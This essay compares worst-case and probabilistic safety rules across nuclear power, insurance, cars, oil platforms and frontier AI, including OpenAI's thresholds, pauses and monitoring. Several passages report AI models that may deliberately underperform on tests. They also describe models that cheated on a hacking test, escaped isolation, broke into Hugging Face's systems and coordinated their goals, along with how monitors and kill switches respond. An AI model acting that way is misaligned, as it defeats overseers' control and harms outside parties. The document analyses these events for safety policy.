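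The minimum protection set by fixed rules is less secure than it sounds, because risk estimates can help determine those rules. The white paper lets regulators use risk assessments to reduce "unnecessary conservatism", and the NRC's 2026 proposal would choose design-basis accidents partly by frequency. If analysts badly underestimate an accident's frequency, it could drop off the fixed list and also look negligible in the probabilistic assessment. The same mistake would then disable both safeguards, a common-cause failure in the analysis.

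Touzet and colleagues take a stricter position on AI, arguing that the probability of some harms "must be zero". No test can achieve that; for example, a reactor that survives a broken pipe can still melt down for another reason. A more defensible version of their claim is that developers should not be allowed to trade the gravest harms against cost.

### A fixed disaster with an estimated cost

The US Treasury combines the methods differently. It describes a disaster in detail and asks insurers to estimate only what the disaster would cost them. The exercise is part of a programme that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. The programme requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares very large losses.

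The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists hijack a cargo jet and blow it up 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, amid the world's largest concentration of data centres, at 11 a.m. on 10 June 2025. At the same moment, they use malware to shut down a large cloud provider. The form specifies the coordinates, the damage at each distance from the blast, the share of nearby workers killed (40%) and how quickly the cloud recovers (a quarter of it within 18 hours and all of it within a week). It includes no question about how likely the scenario is.

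According to the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the insurers' estimates add up to about $14.6 billion. Although nobody knows the probability of the disaster, it is useful to learn that the cloud failure would cost insurers about eight times as much as the damage to buildings and the deaths and injuries among workers combined.

However, the total is not a forecast of the damage. It leaves out small insurers, lawsuits and all uninsured losses. But each insurer had to assume that the attack hit whichever cloud provider would cost it the most. If insurers picked different providers, the total is higher than any single attack would produce.

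Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar exercise for AI. Government and research groups already play out AI disasters in war games, but they don't routinely estimate the losses. Insurers have the staff to do this and regularly make such estimates with their own money at stake. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Many effects of an AI disaster would be familiar even though the disaster itself would be new, since a hospital that loses its records suffers much the same loss whether a terrorist or an AI is responsible.

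Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, so an exercise about one place on one morning could miss most of the damage. They reply that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and that the only way to find out whether AI catastrophes are insurable is to try.

Their claim that the exercise would calm exaggerated fears is less convincing. They say insurers would play down the least plausible disasters, but insurers can't do that on a form with no question about plausibility. In an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) address this problem by proposing that one group invent catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters estimate both their cost and their probability. The insurers' expected loss from the Ashburn attack would be $146 million a year if it happened once a century, but under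 $1.5 million a year if it happened once in 10,000 years.

The Treasury has begun to fill this gap for cyberattacks with a separate computer model. In one exercise it simulated ransomware attacks through an email provider 10,000 times. A group of 23 small insurers would lose at least $51.6 million in about one year out of 20, and over $1.7 billion in about one year out of 1,000.

The payment scheme would be harder to copy than the exercise. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that the programme was not designed for cyber risk and that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber losses companies insure against. The same objection applies to AI, because the programme pays out only for acts the Treasury certifies as terrorism. It wouldn't cover the losses if an AI crashed a cloud provider by accident.

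### Fixed requirements for a model nobody understands

The plan for AI has a serious gap, which Touzet and colleagues acknowledge. Today's large models are too opaque to supply the proof the plan requires. A model can also do so many things, some unexpected, that no list of credible accidents is likely to stay complete, and it may find ways around a safety rule. Testers also can't safely stage a real loss of control over a powerful AI the way they can stage a car crash.

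Probability estimates may not be much help by then either, which would leave both halves of the combined approach weak at the same time. In a footnote, Touzet and colleagues suggest that AI will probably become dangerous enough to need firm guarantees at about the point when estimates become less useful, because models will get top marks on the available tests or deliberately underperform on them.

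Their answer is "verifiable AI", meaning AI whose safety people can prove. Some researchers hope to design systems from the start so that mathematical proofs can cover their behaviour. Others work on interpretability, which could make the workings of existing models clear enough to check. Either way, a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must not do. For the chemical plant's controller, the statement might be "never set the water flow below 300 litres a minute while the feed is open". An exact version of "never help anyone commit murder" is much harder to write, because the same facts about a poison could help a murderer or a doctor. Touzet and colleagues call for urgent investment in this research but say the guarantees are currently unavailable.

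Engineers can get deterministic evidence about the equipment around the model. The metal stops on the plant's water valve, for example, limit the flow whatever command the AI sends. Similarly, if an AI pays a company's bills and the bank rejects every transfer above €10,000 that lacks a manager's signature, a tester can pose as the AI and try to send a larger transfer without the signature.

Barriers work only if the harm has to pass through something that engineers control. When a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the user carries out the next step outside the engineers' control. A filter could block the answer, but it would have to judge what the text means, and a filter that can do this is often another opaque AI model. Barriers also don't help if someone steals a copy of the model and runs it elsewhere.

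For grave harms that no barrier can block, regulators could follow the Navy, which refuses to certify a submarine without verifiable evidence, however good the work on it may be. That rule could keep many frontier models off the market. The alternative is to accept probability estimates for accidents that the fixed list was meant to handle without them. Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

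### Who writes the list

AI developers know their own models best, but they have an incentive to leave out accidents that would be expensive to prevent. Even companies acting in good faith make inconsistent choices, as American reactor builders did in the 1950s when they picked their own maximum credible accidents.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that governments commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. AI companies mostly governed themselves at the time. The standards differ between countries, though. American regulators want a reactor's risk of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, while the French limit is ten times stricter and British regulators rely more on judging each plant under ALARP. Since these countries use broadly similar technology, the differences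 probably have a lot to do with how much risk each will accept.

That is a reason to give the decision to elected politicians, and Britain is moving in this direction. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised an overly cautious culture and recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. In March 2026 the government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted the review's criticism that regulation was too cautious and slow. Ministers told Parliament that an independent panel would review how regulators interpret tolerable risk. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. But a government that wants cheap electricity or a thriving AI industry may prefer a short list.

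The Treasury's exercise suggests a way to limit this problem. Officials write the disaster and insurers work out the cost, so an insurer can't improve its result by choosing a milder attack. *Dark Speculation* also recommends keeping the two groups independent. For frontier models, an outside body could write the list with technical advice from developers. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards hold. The outside body would need to revise the list whenever a new model could do something earlier models couldn't.

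## Worst-case requirements in use for AI today

Engineers who put AI into cars and oil platforms already had lists of accidents to prevent, and most have tried to fit the AI into those lists. Developers of frontier models had no such list, so they wrote their own rules, and governments have largely built on them. Rules for cars usually apply because of a hazard, such as a vision system that misses pedestrians in fog, while rules for frontier models usually apply because of a capability, such as skill at breaking into computers. None of the main rules depends on first estimating a probability, though some require an estimate later.

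### AI inside a dangerous machine

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the body that advises the American government on science, describes how engineers normally assess a safety-critical system. They identify the hazards, then evaluate how likely and how severe each one is to decide what to work on first. After that they write safety requirements, build the system to meet them and test it.

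Machine learning disrupts the later steps. An ordinary component has a written specification, such as "close within 60 seconds", that a tester can check. A learned component's specification is its training data, and nobody can collect an example of every situation. Training also usually minimises the average error, so it trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Suppose a car's detector examines a million pictures of pedestrians, a thousand of them in thick fog. If it misses 500 pedestrians in fog and 500 others, it is 99.9% accurate overall but misses half of those in fog. The National Academies concluded that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they discount rare events in this way.

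The study proposes a remedy closer to worst-case analysis. Designers would list scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in the rain, and set a required accuracy for each, allowing fewer errors where a mistake would do more harm. The detector would then fail the fog scenarios, however high its average accuracy. But this isn't a deterministic test, because designers still have to decide how many missed pedestrians in fog are acceptable.

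Engineers can also restrict an AI to the conditions they have planned for, called its *operational design domain*. For a self-driving system, this might be motorways in daylight and good weather, with a detector that prevents the system from driving in any other conditions. Dobbe's suggestion that Tesla restrict its vision system was a rule of this kind. A hazard such as fog triggers the rule, so engineers don't need to know how often fog occurs.

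The detector is the weak point. It can get the car's position from satellites, but it may need a camera and another learned component to recognise fog, and that component makes mistakes too. If the detector shares a camera with the driving system, one dirty lens could disable both.

Detecting unfamiliar objects is harder still, because a neural network learns only the features it needs to tell its training examples apart. A network that has learned to distinguish cars from vans by their shape may never learn to detect flashing lights, so it could mistake an ambulance for an ordinary van. Engineers can test the detector on unfamiliar objects that they kept out of the training data, but they can't check before release whether those objects resemble the ones the car will encounter, as the National Academies point out. The car should therefore be cautious whenever it is unsure, for example by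 slowing down and looking again if it can't identify something 100 metres ahead.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical software, doubt that engineers can understand a large learned component well enough to trust it. They prefer to rely more on conventional equipment and to guard the component with simpler parts, some of which engineers can verify thoroughly. The metal stops and the temperature trip on the invented chemical plant are such guards. They work because a thermometer can measure the danger directly. A guard that stops a car from hitting a cyclist must first detect the cyclist, which usually takes more AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and suggest using several guards that work in different ways so that they are less likely to fail in the same way.

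ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is an international specification for AI in cars. It requires a carmaker to trace the safety requirements for an AI component back to hazards of the whole vehicle, control the quality of the training and test data, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The carmaker must also keep monitoring the AI once the car is on the road.

The specification builds on an older standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, which combines the two approaches. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and whether the driver could still avoid an accident. The rating leaves out how likely the fault is. Engineers assume that the brakes fail, much as nuclear engineers assume that a pipe breaks, and then ask how often the car is traveling at speed.

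### Oil platforms and design offices

Norwegian law requires oil and gas companies to maintain barriers against major accidents, such as large fires, explosions and spills. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, propose adding AI to the bow-tie diagrams that their employer, the energy company Equinor, already uses for this. An AI application might act as a barrier by shutting down equipment when it detects danger, monitor the condition of other barriers, or help operators find the fault when dozens of alarms go off together.

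The possibility of a major accident triggers the scrutiny, so an AI gets the same scrutiny as a valve or an alarm in the same position. This improves on two habits that Ringstad and colleagues criticise in existing AI guidance: testing the model in isolation from the place where people will use it, and relying on a human supervisor as the final barrier, on the assumption that supervision is possible. They also point out that a plant produces plenty of data about normal running and very little about accidents, so an AI meant to detect problems has the least data on the events that matter most.

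Equinor wants technical barriers to be as independent of one another as practicable. An AI that monitors all of them could undermine that independence if inspectors came to depend on it and it overlooked the same kind of corrosion everywhere. The proposal is still a framework, and Ringstad and colleagues say practical tools for applying it need more work.

Guidance for engineers who use AI as a design tool is much less specific. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, draw on a round table at a Brazilian engineering congress in November 2025. They argue that accurate predictions alone don't justify using an AI in engineering. They say engineers should also validate it, quantify its uncertainty, keep records that let others trace its results, and keep monitoring it. Engineers should treat it as a tool that supports their judgement, and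 they remain accountable for the result.

These principles are sensible, but no particular hazard, capability or probability triggers them, and an inspector would struggle to check whether an engineer had used enough judgement. In the invented structural office, the rule is that the tool shall not run until an engineer has chosen the room's use from the building code. That rule covers far less but is much easier to enforce.

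### How capability became the trigger

A frontier model isn't used in one fixed setting, so its developers can't start from the hazards of a particular vehicle or plant. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described an alternative in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and are prepared to pause if the safeguards aren't ready.

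At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. Every policy in METR's original review, from August 2024, used capability thresholds.

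A capability threshold is much like a design-basis accident. A developer applying a threshold looks only at the first factor in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula, whether the capability exists, and acts as though misuse and harm were close to certain. The developer then does not have to guess what criminals will do. But it also treats a capability that many people want to abuse the same as one that hardly anybody does, unless it considers this difference when choosing which capabilities to track.

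OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. Its first version committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, as the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* explains. Testers would train the model further to bring out its dangerous abilities, then score it with and without its safeguards. Testing a model at its most dangerous is a worst-case method, similar to crash-testing a car with an old igniter on a very cold day.

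The blogger Zvi pointed out in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers, however skilled, can find everything that the whole internet will find after release, so a company has to set its thresholds lower than the level it fears. Engineers use safety factors for the same reason. Zvi worried that OpenAI had set its thresholds too high, and withdrew most of the praise he had given in an earlier draft.

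OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has two main thresholds. The company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI therefore defines the thresholds in advance, but its leaders judge how much protection is sufficient.

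### Assuming that an attacker will retrain the model

In August 2025 OpenAI ran an explicitly worst-case test. It was preparing to release gpt-oss, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. Filters on OpenAI's servers can't protect such a model, and users can train away the safe behaviour it has learned.

OpenAI's researchers assumed that a capable attacker would retrain gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to do harm, and they tried this themselves in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model did worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High capability threshold in both fields. The retrained model was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not greatly extend what they could do. These results contributed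 to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The researchers didn't need to estimate the number of attackers, because the decision depended on what the best of them could achieve. But they still had to choose a worst case, and they chose an attacker about as skilled as OpenAI's own staff, using the methods of 2025. Somebody may later find a better way to retrain the model, and OpenAI can't recall the copies. An irreversible release therefore needs a wider safety margin than one the company can quickly withdraw.

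### When OpenAI stopped work

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the High level. In August 2026 OpenAI applied similar reasoning to the Critical level, which it described as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The company was developing a model called Astra, which early tests suggested was exceptionally good at hacking.

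The tests did not prove that Astra could do this. But OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the possibility, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

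The words "cannot rule out" shift the burden of proof, so a company has to slow down when its tests are inconclusive. Under a rule that required action only on proof of danger, it could carry on. OpenAI's caution was justified in this case. After further testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Many tasks involving Astra stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. The company took these steps partly because of Astra's abilities and partly because, in July, other OpenAI models had escaped their isolation during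 a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored work. If the monitors found a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they were expected to pause the work. Like the operator's rule at the chemical plant, this rule specifies a signal, an action and a time limit, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

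### Safety cases before training

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the requirement at an earlier stage, so that developers would have to document why a frontier reinforcement-learning run is safe before they continue it. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

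卜 describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. The training team argues that its training methods, isolation of the model and monitoring make the run safe. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security weakness, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

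The dissenting report is a good answer to Leveson's complaint that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence against it. The requirement also applies more broadly than before, because a team must make its case whenever it wants to train a frontier model, even if nobody has found a dangerous capability. But the dissenters and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, and the standard of proof is unsettled. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the foundations of frontier AI safety cases need rethinking.

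### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out the safeguards in use since that date. The safeguards follow the principle of defence in depth, and their balance changes as a model moves from research to release. The table follows the summary in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
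|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | On real tasks, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Wherever customers use it | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

The research stage comes closest to traditional worst-case design. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it designs the system that isolates a model on the assumption that the model may misbehave. Three barriers separate a model in training from the internet, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through them. A central system called the Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever the researcher's program is doing. The output also stops if the Control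 Room breaks down. Engineers call this a fail-safe design, and another example is a valve that a spring closes when the power fails.

An incident on 20 September suggests that slow decisions were a bigger problem than the speed of this switch. A configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. That is five times as long as the August rule allowed for the most serious alerts, assuming this counted as one. The delay came from people deciding whether to use the switch, so a faster one would have saved a few minutes at most.

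OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added more blocks in two independent layers. Its monitoring system now halts a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. This is the same improvement as adding a temperature trip to a plant that had only an alarm and an operator.

The isolation ends when staff start using the model for real work, because it would be of little use to them without access to their messages or code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on filters, and its evidence for both comes from tests. A deterministic barrier is therefore available mainly while the model is isolated, and the company has to rely on the safeguards that are hardest to prove once millions of people can use the model.

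Outsiders have begun to check some of this. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and on what the assessors can publish.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies based on capabilities. Anthropic committed to writing an "affirmative case" if a model reached one advanced threshold. The case would identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them to "acceptable levels". Google DeepMind set "alert thresholds", and if a model reached one, the company would prepare a response plan for its safety councils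 to approve. Anthropic's requirement was closer to a safety case, because the company had to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. Google DeepMind's response plan would describe what the company intended to do, and somebody would still have to judge whether that was enough.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) now require developers to manage the most serious risks. Developers can choose to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. A proposal for American federal rules, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further than the European and Californian rules.

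| Rules | Trigger | Role of probability |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Capability, which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation | Developers estimate the probability and severity of harm |
| California's SB 53 | Training computation, with the strictest duties for companies with high revenue | The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks but sets no numerical limit |
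| US federal proposal | A hazard level, which officials would assign | None specified |

Some AI rules use the amount of computation in a model's training as a rough measure of its capability. The EU presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher. Officials can check the amount of computation without any safety tests. But a more efficient method could produce an equally dangerous model with less computation, so regulators will need to revise the thresholds.

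The EU Code then comes closest to the combined approach that Touzet and colleagues recommend. Developers describe scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, model how each might unfold, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk that they set in advance. The estimates can be in words instead of numbers. This is realistic given how uncertain the figures for AI-assisted ransomware were, but it makes the estimates harder to check.

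SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, according to a CIO Dive article on OpenAI's response to the law. The largest companies must publish their thresholds and safeguards. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable", which excludes far-fetched accidents without setting a numerical cutoff, as "credible" did in the old reactor rules.

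These rules do not require every safeguard that OpenAI introduced in 2026. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with the European and Californian rules. The risk-assessment process in that document covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases, where they might get around human oversight. OpenAI's pauses in August and September, however, concerned models that were still in training.

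In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found a similar gap. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's rules. One concerns controls on training, internal use and containment, and others concern the power to stop a dangerous model and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee favours a "prevention of harm approach", but the first and more basic gap on its list is that nobody has defined which harms the rules should prevent or how much risk is acceptable. Without those definitions, a regulator cannot use either a worst-case rule or a probability estimate to decide when a model is safe enough.

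Under the American proposal, government officials from the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, among others, would define a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them, after testing them against real incidents. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks, to check the safeguards. OpenAI's embedded assessors have a similar role, but at the company's invitation.

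The proposal bases its scale on two existing ones, the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The nuclear categories illustrate worst-case reasoning. Officials classify a facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds and how far the harm could spread if the material escaped with nothing to stop it, and they don't lower the category even if an escape is unlikely.

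The equivalent for AI would be to grade a model by what it could do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. This is harder than grading a facility by the weight of its plutonium, because a model's abilities can grow when users give it new tools or find better ways to instruct it. Examiners would therefore have to grade the same model more than once.

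## Can the worst cases be listed in advance?

Examiners can grade a model only by the possible harms that somebody has thought of. An engineer can't write a rule against an accident nobody has imagined, though a rule written for another reason may still prevent it.

PRA has the same weakness, because an accident sequence that isn't on the list adds nothing to the total. Before allowing for shared failures, the analyst at the invented chemical plant estimated one explosion in about 67,000 years. Suppose nobody has considered that a supplier might send the wrong solvent, and this will cause an explosion once in 1,000 years. Explosions will then be nearly 70 times as frequent as estimated.

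Leaving out a case is arguably worse for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) than for a fixed list, because the PRA total is supposed to cover everything, and an omission can only make it too low.

How much this matters depends on how often serious accidents have causes nobody imagined, rather than causes people knew about but did not address.

### The wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the grid. The running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency generators started. Then a tsunami flooded the site. The plant's design allowed for a wave of 5.7 metres, according to a Greenpeace report, *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)* ("Lessons of Fukushima"). The tsunami was up to 15 metres high, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The plant lost almost all its power,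 and three reactor cores overheated and melted.

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant planned for tsunamis but underestimated their height. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that they relied mainly on historical records. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although equally strong ones had struck similar geological settings elsewhere in recent decades. The designers had left generous margins for shaking, and the IAEA found no sign that the earthquake damaged the main safety equipment, but the design had no comparable margin for flooding.

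In 2002 a government body published an earthquake assessment that, according to JURIST, indicated that a tsunami of up to 15.6 metres was possible. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later used the assessment in a trial calculation and got flood levels close to those of 2011. TEPCO was still studying the question when the tsunami struck, and had added no protection. The IAEA found, as quoted by International Business Times, that the regulator did not make TEPCO act promptly. According to the Greenpeace report, TEPCO told the regulator about a possible wave of more than 10 metres only four days before the disaster.

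Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court called the 2002 assessment "scientifically credible" and ordered former executives to pay 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned this in June 2025, holding that the tsunami predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate action, as MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports. The courts disagreed about whether the warning was strong enough to act on, but someone had already considered the tsunami and calculated its height.

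Neither kind of safety analysis led TEPCO to protect the plant from flooding. The IAEA found that the plant's safety analyses had missed this vulnerability. The probabilistic studies left out flooding inside the buildings and made optimistic assumptions about the operators. TEPCO's account mentions a 2006 report in which the company tried out a new method for estimating the probability of tsunamis, using the Fukushima sites. The flood caused simultaneous failures in the plant's first three layers of protection, a common-cause failure on a very large scale.

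Regulators then paid more attention to *beyond-design-basis accidents*, meaning accidents worse than those on a plant's fixed list. Japan had required little preparation for them, and TEPCO's emergency guidelines did not cover several reactors losing power together. Rules that took effect in 2013 required Japanese plants to reassess earthquakes and tsunamis, strengthen protection against any single cause that could disable every safety function, and prepare for a damaged core or containment. Other countries tested their plants against extreme natural hazards and added backup power and water supplies.

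In 2026, the NRC proposed sorting accidents by frequency and applying less demanding analysis to the rarer ones. Before 2011, experts using this method would probably have put the Fukushima tsunami in the less demanding category.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a major cause was that the models were trying to cheat on the test.

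OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure and ran the tests on isolated virtual computers to limit what the models could do to the outside world. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security companies had seen similar escapes. The head of one company, Horizon3.ai, said that its AI agent had gotten out of a home network in 2019.

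OpenAI also had more specific warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team investigated an outage that the agents had caused, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and let testing resume. Those leading the response did not realise how significant the messages were. The agents broke into Hugging Face within a week.

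OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to these tests. They included automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This somewhat overstates what the monitors could have done at the time, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve them. In a more informative later experiment, OpenAI ran similar tests with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

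So the main gaps were in safeguards and in the response to warnings. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. But OpenAI also does not seem to have foreseen that agents with separate tasks would team up, share discoveries and adopt one another's goals. Better security controls would not remove that tendency, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect such controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

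Earlier accidents with AI in cars followed a similar pattern. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) point out that Uber and Tesla were in effect testing unfinished systems on public roads, where some failures were to be expected. Federal investigators focused on the lack of adequate safety measures. Uber's managers, for example, could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did so before one of the company's cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018.

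Kroll and colleagues claim that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger, Bhopal and Fukushima but did not act on them. The cases here support this, but investigators who know how an accident ended can usually find somebody who predicted it. They seldom count the equally serious warnings about accidents that never happened.

### Would another team find the same hazards?

One way to estimate how many hazards an ordinary analysis misses is to have two teams analyse the same system separately and compare their lists. Famous disasters can't provide this estimate.

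Suppose one team finds 40 hazards at the chemical plant and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 30 hazards are half of the total, so there are about 60. The two lists contain 50 different hazards, so about ten are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish are in the next.

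The estimate is probably too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook similar things. If neither team considers that someone might sabotage the plant, their lists can overlap almost perfectly and still omit that possibility.

The teams' lists may also differ for harmless reasons. *The Competence Shadow* asserts, without an experiment, that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, because they would divide it differently and include different amounts of detail. Anyone comparing the lists would have to check whether they describe the same accidents, even in different words.

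Comparisons between techniques have a similar limitation. Those that Leveson and Thomas cite in favour of STPA are evidence that the older techniques' lists were incomplete, but they can't show that STPA's are complete, because nobody has a full list to check them against. A team that believes in STPA may also work harder when using it. A fairer test would give equally experienced teams the same amount of time and hide from the judges which technique had produced each hazard.

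### AI as a source of hazards to consider

AI can produce long lists of possible worst cases with little effort. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that a language model do much of the work of an STPA hazard analysis while people make the important decisions. It argues that developers often say a problem could not have been anticipated when they mean only that nobody anticipated it.

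Hong and colleagues use the example of an app that recommends walking trails. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 20 groups of people or organisations with a stake in the app, 145 losses these groups might suffer and 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2, then helped merge the hazards into 50. One was that the app might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. They say they would not have anticipated hazards like this without such a systematic analysis.

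Fifty is still far more than the seven to ten hazards that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some aren't hazards in their sense. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing control. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of the fifty: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They designed none for the dangerous trail, which could kill someone. Their example was only an illustration, but it shows how easily a list that takes little effort to produce can grow beyond what a team has time to deal with.

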